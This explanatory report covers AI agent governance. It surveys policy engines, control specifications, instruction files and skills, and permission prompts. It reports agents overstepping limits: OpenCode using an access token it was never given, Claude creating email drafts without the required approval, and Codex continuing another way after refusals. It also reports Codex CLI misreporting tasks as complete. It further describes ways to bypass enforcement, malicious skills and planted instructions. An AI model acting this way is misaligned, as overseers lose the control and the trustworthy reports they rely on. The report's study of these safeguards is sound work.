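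There is little independent evidence about the toolkit. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review from September 2026, found no cited production deployments. It also mentioned an outside security review that called the architecture sound on paper but published ways to bypass the enforcement. The toolkit's more than 9,500 automated tests check that the software behaves as its developers intended, but passing them doesn't show that it can resist an attacker.

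A better test would give the same agent the same work with and without the toolkit, and let attackers read the rules and adapt to them. Testers would count harmful outcomes, including those the policy permits. They would also count the legitimate tasks the toolkit blocked, because otherwise a policy that denied everything would score best.

Some practitioners run useful tests on a smaller scale. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) built an insurance-claims agent on Microsoft's Azure cloud to test Azure's own access controls, without using the toolkit. When Wiggers asked the agent to open a salary file it had no permission to read, the model declined. Wiggers didn't count that as a success, because the model might comply with the same request another time. The drill then tried to read the file directly, and Wiggers counted it as a success when the storage service denied access.

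### What the borrowed ideas bring with them

A processor's privilege rings work because an ordinary program cannot rewrite the hardware that confines it. But the toolkit's policy engine is usually a library inside the same program as the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a compromised agent, or any code with access to that program, could change the policy, skip the check or call tools directly. *AgentKernel* promotes a rival design, but Microsoft's own documentation supports the paper's main point by describing the toolkit as application-level software, not operating-system isolation.

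Companies can run the engine in a separate container beside the agent, as mosiddi recommends for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. This makes it harder for the agent to edit the policy. But if the shop has given the agent the mailbox password, code running inside the agent's container could contact the mail server directly and bypass the check. To prevent this, the tools have to accept only calls that have gone through the check.

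Cryptographic identity comes from large web services, where programs prove their identity before exchanging data. It stops a stranger's program from impersonating the shop's agent. It doesn't help when the real agent has followed a stranger's instructions, because the agent will sign the harmful message with its own valid key. The checks can also fail if they are badly coded. Microsoft traced two incidents to trust checks that approved everyone because programmers had left them as placeholders.

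The reliability features come from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. Teams in this field set an error budget, a small amount of failure they tolerate so they can keep releasing changes. The toolkit restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. That works reasonably well when failures are minor and similar, such as pages that don't load. But if the shop's agent makes 5,000 calls a day, it could attempt 50 forbidden ones without exceeding the limit, and a single one that got through could expose Dana's address.

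How quickly a kill switch stops an agent depends on where the switch is. When Wiggers revoked the claims agent's access to its files, the agent completed six more reads over the next 60 seconds. Microsoft warns that such changes can take up to ten minutes to take effect. Wiggers therefore put a separate switch in the gateway that carries the agent's calls to its model. The gateway checks each call against a list of disabled agents. An agent that can't reach its model can't choose a next step, although a tool call already under way might still finish.

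### Two specifications with the same initials

Within a week in 2026, two groups published open specifications for checking agents' actions, both abbreviated ACS. The Agent Control Standard appeared first, on 27 May, at a security summit that Zenity organised. Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification on 2 June. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) compared it to the Model Context Protocol and called it an "open industry specification". Both ACS specifications use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them.

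| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.1.0 | 0.3.1 beta |
| Where checks happen | Session start and end, user message, tool call, memory reads and writes, document retrieval, creation of another agent, response | Session start and end, input, before and after the model, before and after a tool, output |
| Verdicts | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, deny, transform, escalate, warn |
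| Further scope | Log formats and a live inventory of the agent's components | Data labels, attached classifiers and routing of approvals |
| Named supporters | Pillar Security, WitnessAI | IBM, KPMG, Zscaler, CrewAI and others |
| Steward | OWASP | Microsoft |

The verdicts are similar. "Modify" and "transform" both let software remove an address from a message before it is sent, and "ask" and "escalate" both bring in a person. The standard's press release gave only the first three of its five verdicts. The full list comes from *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, a founding contributor's account (Fogel, 2026). Microsoft's June announcement mentioned five checkpoints, but its *Agent Control Specification* lists eight.

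The choice of checkpoints matters more. The Agent Control Standard has separate hooks for reading and writing memory, so a company could stop a false note before the agent stores it. Microsoft's specification covers memory only when the agent reaches it through a tool or when the contents appear in the model's input. But it also checks everything going into the model just before it runs, which suits a company worried about sending customer data to the model's provider.

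Contributors to the Agent Control Standard may have found it easier to agree on recording agents' actions than on stopping them. One copy of the project's roadmap, which may be out of date, puts agents that support "deny" and "modify" in the last stage, after logging and inventories. Companies adopted DevSecOps in a similar order, with detection before prevention.

By September 2026 the standard had a neutral host, OWASP. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as part of the group's generative AI security project. The people coordinating the work at launch were less neutral, since Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros were both from Zenity. Both had also worked on OWASP's AI risk lists, and according to Zenity, Bargury also co-leads OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. OWASP announced the standard together with its new sponsors, one of which, WitnessAI, praised it in the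 announcement. OWASP can provide open meetings and a procedure for objections, as it did after the A7 dispute, but a standard written mainly by one company's staff will probably still suit that company's product.

Microsoft has kept its specification in the toolkit's own code repository, where the project describes the source as its own. The toolkit's copy already differs from the original. For example, it replaces the way rules alter a message. Lorenze Jay of CrewAI supported the specification because guardrails should be "not tied to any single vendor", but for now Microsoft alone decides what the official text says.

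Many of the endorsements are also sales pitches. Chris McHenry of Aviatrix, which sells cloud firewalls, wrote that a shared standard is "only as strong as the layer that enforces it" and named his company's firewall as that layer. Bigspin's endorsement praises something called AgentShield and never mentions the specification.

### Amazon's and Google's controls

Amazon and Google have put similar checks into their own platforms. Amazon introduced a policy feature for its agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025. The feature checks tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code, so a hijacked agent can't edit the rules as it might if they were in a library in its own program. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language Amazon developed. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it.

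Google splits these controls between two products. Its Agent Development Kit lets a developer attach a function that runs before each tool call and can block it, but the rule has to be written as ordinary code. Model Armor, a separate Google Cloud service, screens prompts and responses for injected instructions and sensitive data. For the shop, the Amazon approach would suit the rule about Dana's address best, because security staff could read and change the rule without modifying the agent. Model Armor might flag a suspicious email, but it has the usual weakness of filters.

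These products overlap with Microsoft's despite their separate branding. Microsoft's toolkit accepts rules written in Cedar and attaches to Google's kit through its plug-in system. A company could therefore move some of its rules between clouds, but moving the snapshots would be harder because each platform records different facts about what the agent has done.

### Defaults, plug-ins and ownership

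Microsoft wrote in its launch post that "Optional security tends to go unadopted", but it warns in its list of limitations that the older policy evaluator allows everything if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policies. A dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode denies whatever the rules don't permit, but the developer has to turn it on. The newer specification is safer because it denies an action when a check fails with an error, but developers still have to write the rules.

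The toolkit's defaults matter because it reaches developers through products they already use. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, offers a plug-in for the toolkit in its marketplace, and adapters connect it to more than 20 frameworks. Guides explain how to run it on Azure, Amazon's cloud and Google's, and other documents match it to the EU AI Act and common security audits. A developer at the shop who follows a guide will probably start with the sample policies, the four rings and the 1% limit. mosiddi warns that companies must review and customise the samples, but, as with DevSecOps, many developers probably won't find the time.

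Along with the settings, these developers adopt the assumptions that harm comes from actions software can intercept and that the company running the agent is acting properly. If the shop's managers wrote a harmful policy, the toolkit would enforce it. Rubinlake points out that the format also makes legal and compliance staff depend on engineers, because changing a policy means editing a file, running tests and releasing new software.

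Microsoft has a commercial interest in the toolkit, since a company that learns to write agent policies with the free toolkit may then pay Microsoft to run them. Microsoft recommends filling some of the toolkit's gaps with Azure AI Content Safety, a paid service, and it promoted the specification alongside Foundry, its platform for building agents. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (November 2026) described a managed policy engine in Foundry that combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgements by language models.

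The free code also has benefits. The core packages work without Azure or any other cloud service and store policies in standard formats. Outsiders can read the code, and they reported several of the weaknesses in Microsoft's published list, including the missing-policy problem, a finding Microsoft credits to the security firm Periculo. Buyers of a closed product would have had to find that problem themselves.

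At launch, Microsoft hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation so that no single vendor would control it. It had not done so by September 2026, and Rubinlake found that one person still did most of the work. The software remained a public preview whose interfaces could change. Version 4 had already merged 45 packages into 5, and the rules engine for version 5 was at an early test stage in June, according to Agent Governance Toolkit's *agt-policies*. A foundation could give other companies a formal vote, but Microsoft would still make most of the decisions unless those companies also paid engineers to work on the code.

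## How rules are copied in instruction files and skills

Many developers guide coding agents with plain-English instructions, which are simpler to write than the coded rules that a policy engine enforces. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, tells a coding agent how to behave in a project. A skill is a reusable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. Anyone can copy either into another project in seconds, so rules spread among people who have never discussed them.

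The online shop's developers, for example, might use a coding agent to maintain the shop's software, with an AGENTS.md file that reads:

```
Run all the tests before you say you have finished.
Never run npm publish.
Never write a customer's address to the logs.
```

Running `npm publish` could upload the shop's code to a public site, where anyone could download it.

### How the text reaches the agent

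Coding agents read the instruction file at the start of each session and add its text to the model's input. The file they read depends on the product. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a version of Claude Code that read CLAUDE.md automatically but ignored AGENTS.md unless a line in CLAUDE.md imported it. Claude Code also read CLAUDE.md files in subfolders once its work involved those folders.

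Skills load in stages to save space in the model's input, according to *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026). At first the agent reads only each skill's name and description. If a description matches the task, the agent reads the skill's main file, SKILL.md. It opens scripts or reference documents only when the instructions in SKILL.md call for them.

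A rule inside a skill has no effect until the skill loads. If the shop kept its rule about addresses in a logging skill, an agent that added a log line while fixing something else might never load the rule. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports automated checks on 138,133 public skills, which found that 52.3% lacked guidance on when to use them. In a simple keyword search, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when the description was defective. Real agents choose skills with a language model, so the gap could differ in practice.

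Agents rarely look for rules kept elsewhere. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou on open-source projects with a policy on AI contributions. Without a reminder, agents opened the policy in only 12 of 347 runs.

### Who looks after the formats

CLAUDE.md is the instruction file for Anthropic's Claude Code. In August 2025 OpenAI released AGENTS.md as a common file for coding agents from different companies, and McMillan cites a figure of more than 40,000 open-source projects using it. That December, OpenAI gave AGENTS.md to the new Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation, whose founding members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects.

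Anthropic also introduced skills in October 2025 and published their format as an open specification two months later. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as supported by Anthropic. The specification requires a name and a description, and recommends keeping the main file under 500 lines. These modest rules have had limited effect, since 89.3% of the skills that Zhang and colleagues examined failed at least one check based on the specification. Many of the failures were minor, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading.

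Neither the AGENTS.md format nor the skills format specifies what the rules should be. AGENTS.md has no required sections, so the foundation mainly maintains a file name and a convention about where agents look for it. Other projects can copy a line from an instruction file without anyone having approved it, whereas OWASP's volunteers argued for months over one entry in the 2017 Top 10.

### Copied once and rarely updated

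To see how skills travel, Gao and colleagues collected 18,463 from skills.sh, a public registry, and 23,199 from software projects on GitHub. They looked for project skills with the same name as a registry skill, then scored how similar the two texts were:

similarity = 2 × shared characters ÷ (length of one text + length of the other)

The shared characters are the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other characters come between them. The researchers counted a pair as a copy if the names matched and the score was at least 0.1. Two of them checked 30 pairs scoring between 0.1 and 0.3 and judged 28 to be copies. They also checked 30 same-name pairs scoring below 0.1 and found that all were independent.

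This method found 3,709 links between registry and project skills. Of these, 70.3% scored at least 0.99, which Gao and colleagues call near-verbatim. Such a copy can still differ from the original in an important way. If the shop copied a 5,000-character skill and added a 100-character sentence telling the agent to delete old files without asking, the score would be 2 × 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 5,100), or 0.99.

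The method misses renamed copies and some heavily rewritten ones. It also can't find copies of skills from other registries, or of skills with fewer than 20 installs, which the researchers left out. The 16% of project skills they traced to the registry is therefore probably an underestimate. In a few cases, a developer may have written the skill for a project first and published it to the registry later.

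The researchers analyzed changes in the 2,462 links that involved software engineering. As of 4 May 2026, developers had made no local changes to 53% of these copies since adopting them. Skills were only about seven months old by then, so some of these copies will have changed since. Of the unchanged copies, 40.2% came from a registry skill that its author had since updated. In 689 cases both the copy and the original had changed, and 62.3% of those copies did not include the original's update.

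Wu and colleagues saw something similar in forks, which are copies of whole projects on GitHub. They started with 67,264 forks of six popular skill collections and discarded about 90% because nobody had added anything to them after the first five minutes. Some people probably made these forks only as bookmarks.

Gao and colleagues also read 188 of the 621 copies that adopters had altered when they first added them. Most of the edits were to local details such as formatting, file paths and tools. Adopters changed instructions about interacting with the user in only 1.6% of the altered copies, instructions about monitoring a task in 0.5%, and instructions about what to do after a failure in 5.9%. They changed other rules of conduct more often, editing a prohibition or a recommendation in 30.9% of the altered copies. That is roughly 8% of all copies, since adopters altered only a quarter of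 them.

The original author of a skill therefore has a lot of influence. One project-management skill in the study tells the agent to get confirmation before it deletes a branch, and most copies of such a skill will keep that instruction. If the author forgot it, few adopters will add it.

### Similar skills across a marketplace

Copying looks even more common inside marketplaces. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills listed on SkillsMP. The program used in the study scored the metadata, prose and code of each pair separately, then combined the scores, so it could recognise renamed copies. It matched 66.8% of the skills with at least one other, and in 95.3% of the matching pairs the two skills had different authors. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates.

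The share depends on how strict the program is, and rose to 89.0% at a looser setting. The share also measures similarity, which doesn't prove copying. Two people who ask the same AI model for a skill on the same subject might get similar text, and Zhang and colleagues found explicit signs of AI generation in at least 14.4% of public skills. SkillsMP gathers skills from GitHub automatically, so a project's own copy can appear as a separate listing. Some accounts also republish other people's skills in bulk, although leaving out the ten largest accounts only lowers the share to 56.1%.

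Attackers copy skills as well. In January 2026 a campaign called ClawHavoc put more than 1,200 malicious skills into the marketplace for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. Zhu and colleagues found 22 skills in their collection that installed the campaign's malware. Most similar skills contained the same legitimate text but no malware, so the attackers had probably copied ordinary skills and added the malware. A marketplace can therefore use similarity to choose which skills to inspect, but similarity alone doesn't show that a skill is malicious.

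### "Never run this" and "never log secrets"

Yan (2026) reports in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* that *Agent READMEs*, a survey of 2,303 instruction files, found security content in only 14.8% of them. Yan also checked how many of the security rules developers do write could be enforced without extra code by Claude Code's built-in controls, such as permission rules that block a named command.

A program searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for lines containing words such as "must", "never" and "do not". It found 4,661, and an AI model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model also judged whether a built-in control matched each rule, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 lines. The rules below come from Yan's examples.

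| Written rule | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Never run npm publish" | Yes | Software can recognise the command and block it |
| "commit and push only when asked" | Yes | Software can ask the user each time |
| "run npm publish only when cutting a release" | No | Software can't tell whether this is a release |
| "never put customer secrets in logs" | No | No built-in control can recognise a secret in a log |

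A permission rule can enforce the shop's ban on `npm publish` by comparing each command with that fixed text. The ban on logging any address depends on what the text means. An address can appear in thousands of forms, and the agent may write code that logs one only after the software goes live. A developer who reads both bans in the same file can't tell that software can enforce only the first.

Only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control when the control had to cover the whole rule and constrain the agent. When the control only had to target the right command, file or website, the share was 14.3% by one practitioner's labels and 16.6% by the AI model's. Yan treats the 4.4% figure as the main result and summarises the range as about 4 to 16%.

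The search for rule words found 63 of the 95 security rules that a practitioner identified by reading 50 files in full, a recall of 66.3%. It often missed rules phrased as plain statements, for example a rule like "customer data stays on the server". Nobody knows whether the rules it missed have matching controls more or less often than the ones it found.

These projects may also have protections that the low percentages don't reflect. Yan excluded controls that require code, so a team that scans every change for secrets would still count as having no match. Yan didn't check whether developers had turned on the controls that do exist. The sample also leans towards small, recent projects, and 58% had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like, so an established company might have more protection around its instruction file.

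### One rules file, four agents

A rule that no software enforces may still work if the model follows it. McMillan tested this with a harmless rule that told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. Over 1,650 sessions, neither the instruction file's length nor the rule's position made a detectable difference to how often the agent complied, although developers' advice includes keeping such files under about 300 lines. Splitting the instructions across several files or contradicting the rule in another file made no detectable difference either. Compliance did tend to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, though McMillan noticed this only while analysing the results. These findings may not apply to security rules, which can keep an agent from finishing its task in a way that adding a comment does not.

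Dhuri's experiment, published in November 2026, tested rules that could interfere with the agents' work. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and registered the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run. Four coding agents then worked on small software projects with the rules file, with a neutral file of about the same length, or with neither. Claude Code worked on twenty projects and the others on about twelve each. Dhuri scored the results with tests that the agents couldn't read.

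| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The percentages are average shares of hidden tests passed. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, lost a third of its score because two rules in the file conflicted. The agent had to do exactly what each task specified, but it also had to require an identifying key on any request that might be repeated, such as a payment, so that repeating it would do no further harm. Codex CLI required this key even where the task hadn't mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. In 11 of its 36 steps, its own tests passed and it reported the task complete, although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

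Dhuri had not planned this conflict, and a better-written file might not have hurt Codex CLI. But real teams also write rules that conflict, and other projects may copy them for use with a different agent. The file didn't reduce bugs either, because Dhuri's checkers found no real bugs of the kinds they looked for, with or without it.

The experiment also tested whether the file kept agents from doing forbidden things. Three of the agents, running without permission prompts, faced four temptations: an old route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in something they read, and a recommendation to install an unknown package. For the first three, Dhuri built a gate, an ordinary filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the gate, both with the rules file and with no file. By mistake, the script ran these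 two groups only with the gate, and only agents given the neutral file ran without it.

So nobody knows how often the agents would have succeeded with the rules file and no gate. According to the gate's log, agents tried something forbidden in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file, and OpenCode made every attempt. These numbers are far too small to compare. If the true rate without a file were 3 in 45, showing that a rules file had halved it would take roughly 670 runs in each group, by a standard power calculation. The package test avoided this problem because it had no gate, but no agent installed the package in either group.

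One result does suggest that the rules file influenced behaviour. OpenCode found an access token that it had not been given for the task, and used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using such a credential, and the token never reached the service in the five runs with that file. In one of those runs, however, OpenCode tried to use a token it had found, and the gate blocked the request. These results fit Dhuri's conclusion that the file acted as advice, but they can't show how well the advice works because the comparison needed to measure that is missing.

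### Reach without enforcement

Copying can spread a norm without persuading anyone of it. A developer who installs a skill accepts its rules along with its useful instructions, perhaps without reading them. A rule that appears in a thousand projects may reflect one person's judgement, in which case counting the files would exaggerate how many people support it. This resembles the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described, except that the developer may not know what the rule is.

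Corrections to a rule don't spread as easily as the rule itself. A dependency scanner can warn every project that lists a flawed library, but a copied skill usually has no such link to its source, and adopters often delete the licence and the author's name. Old rules can do harm because agents may follow them even after the project has changed. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions made them follow the current code in 91.4% of choices.

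Editing a skill to make it safer doesn't always work. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, ran two security scanners before and after 876 changes that developers made for security reasons. The number of serious warnings usually stayed the same. It fell after 15.2% of the changes according to one scanner and 10.8% according to the other. Scanners can miss improvements in prose, so the share of changes that made skills safer may be higher. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of the adapted skills they studied had added security-sensitive content. Reviewers who look only at code would miss any that appears in the instructions.

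Turning the rules into checks seems to help more. Dhuri reports that ContextCov, a research tool that converts rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, reached 88.3% compliance, against 67.0% when the model only read the rules. Yan suggests that agents should show developers which of their rules a control enforces. The shop's developers would then learn that software could block `npm publish`, but that keeping Dana Reyes's address out of the logs still depended on the model.

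## How developers grant permissions in daily work

Unlike an instruction file, which an agent can ignore, a permission prompt lets a developer stop the agent by refusing. Coding agents long relied on these prompts to keep developers in charge. In 2026, several studies suggested that people approve many of them with little thought, and Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

### Ask, allow in advance, or let a model decide

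Suppose one of the online shop's developers tells a coding agent to fix the page where customers enter their address. The agent needs to edit a file, install a package and run the tests. The developer can approve or reject each action as it comes up, or set rules in advance, such as always allowing the tests. The product can also use a second model to review each action and allow the safe ones.

Claude Code combines these approaches in six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes.

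| Mode | What runs without asking the developer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other listed actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands a second model approves, where auto mode is available |
| Auto | Everything, subject to a second model's checks |
| Don't ask | Reading and tools approved in advance (the rest is mostly refused) |
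| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, so the shop's ban on `npm publish` would hold even in the last one.

Many developers never look at such a list and just use the default settings. Vonk had chosen auto mode months before it became the default, but pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

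Developers work around a cautious default once they lose patience with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from June, when the product still asked for permission by default. By then, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

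Copying a project spreads its instruction files but not bypass mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's own settings specify bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode instead.

### What developers check before they approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permissions and then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same patterns. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, though 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Interviewees mainly understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning an agent displayed, and were less sure where their data went or what several agents were doing at once.

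The questions about permissions went to the 107 respondents who had noticed permission requests or weren't sure whether they had. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Yet 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. How careful people say they are seems to depend on how the question is worded, and they probably overstate it.

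Respondents were clearer about what made them approve or refuse:

| Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
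| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56.1% |

Most of these are sensible rules of thumb, but trusting read-only access can be a mistake. The shop's support agent only reads Dana Reyes's record, but reading it is the first step in leaking it. A developer who judges each request separately may approve the read because it changes nothing and later approve an email because it looks routine.

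A permission also does little to define how far an agent should go. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products should let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the shop's developer refuses `npm publish`, for example, they presumably don't want the agent to upload the code some other way.

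### Fatigue or preference

About a third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee stopped worrying about permissions once the requests became familiar. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as a lasting preference. Some proposed permission systems learn from past choices, so a developer who clicks "allow" twenty times at the end of a long day could cause such a system to stop requesting approval.

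Some of developers' growing ease with granting permissions is reasonable. Most requests probably are harmless, and in the same survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times. We can't tell from approval counts alone whether people approve out of fatigue or earned trust. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. This suggests that users do refuse proposals when they stop to consider them, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

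Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading a password file, for example, may leave no trace in the finished code, so code review may not catch it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, perhaps because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. The result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents makes them check more carefully.

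Code review also seems to loosen with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved over the same period, which could justify some of the rise in approvals.

Paying more attention to a permission prompt wouldn't help if the prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user approval contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31 a prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. One such command is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the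 script contains.

### When users write the rules

People who tire of deciding case by case could instead decide once in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

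One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
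| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They differed significantly from the first group, but after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, their difference from the model-review group was not statistically significant.

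Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that rule. Their choice was understandable, because they couldn't have known when they set the rule which actions it would block.

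This explains why the rules did little good, but not why this group approved more than the people who saw every action. Part of the reason may be that those who disliked an action had already blocked it with "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. It can't be the only reason, because even counting the overreach actions that "never" rules blocked, 60.4% went ahead in this group and 40.3% in the first. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show that.

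In the model-review group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants for approval, and they approved nearly half. The protection such a reviewer gives therefore depends on how well people judge the actions it sends them.

Nobody in the experiment risked their own money or messages, and participants welcomed some of the overreach. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Developers may also write rules differently. The Claude Code users who allowed all Python commands in advance had made a firm decision, but it was so broad that it gave them little protection.

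### Research systems and commercial agents

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to constant prompts, but few resemble commercial products. Michael and Roesner compared 21 research systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve of the research systems reduced the work of setting permissions and eleven based their rules on formal methods, but none combined both with deterministic enforcement. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to let a model decide with little explanation.

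The commercial agents were better at letting users change or revoke a permission later, which only six of the research systems clearly allowed. But Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw an agent's access to a folder within a session, and the agent still had that access when a user reopened an old session.

The most troubling case involved the ordinary Claude chatbot, which offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The request appeared in the browser's log with the label `approvalRequired: false`, and when asked, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the user's instruction. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. A draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to approve each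 action, and only blocking the tool would have guaranteed that Claude didn't act without approval.

Most of the research systems either have no stated threat model or guard against mistakes by the agent. Only GuardAgent's threat model includes malicious users, and only GAAP's includes the provider as an adversary. Trust in the provider matters more when a model replaces the permission prompt, because the same company may then supply both the agent and its reviewer.

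### How Claude Code moved to automatic review

Claude Code used to be read-only by default and needed approval to edit files or run commands, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called those defaults "purposefully conservative" when it introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March. Anthropic opened auto mode to all users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Version 2.1.283 made it the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

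Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reviews an agent's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project needs no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier. The classifier runs a fast first check that is biased towards blocking, then a slower second check on whatever the first one flagged. A separate program scans the text the agent reads for prompt injections.

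When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to prompting the user for approval. This avoids the weakness in Yan's experiment, where people approved what the model had flagged. But it makes the interviewee's problem with Codex more common, because the agent now routinely continues after a refusal. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block, but this is again an instruction the model may or may not follow.

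Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone hijacks it, or it is misaligned. The company tuned the classifier to the first two because it had examples of both. It wrote in March that it did not currently see misaligned behaviour in practice. In principle, the classifier can block an action whatever the cause.

### Anthropic's evidence and its critics

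Anthropic's main argument for the new default is that permission prompts protect people less than they appear to. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

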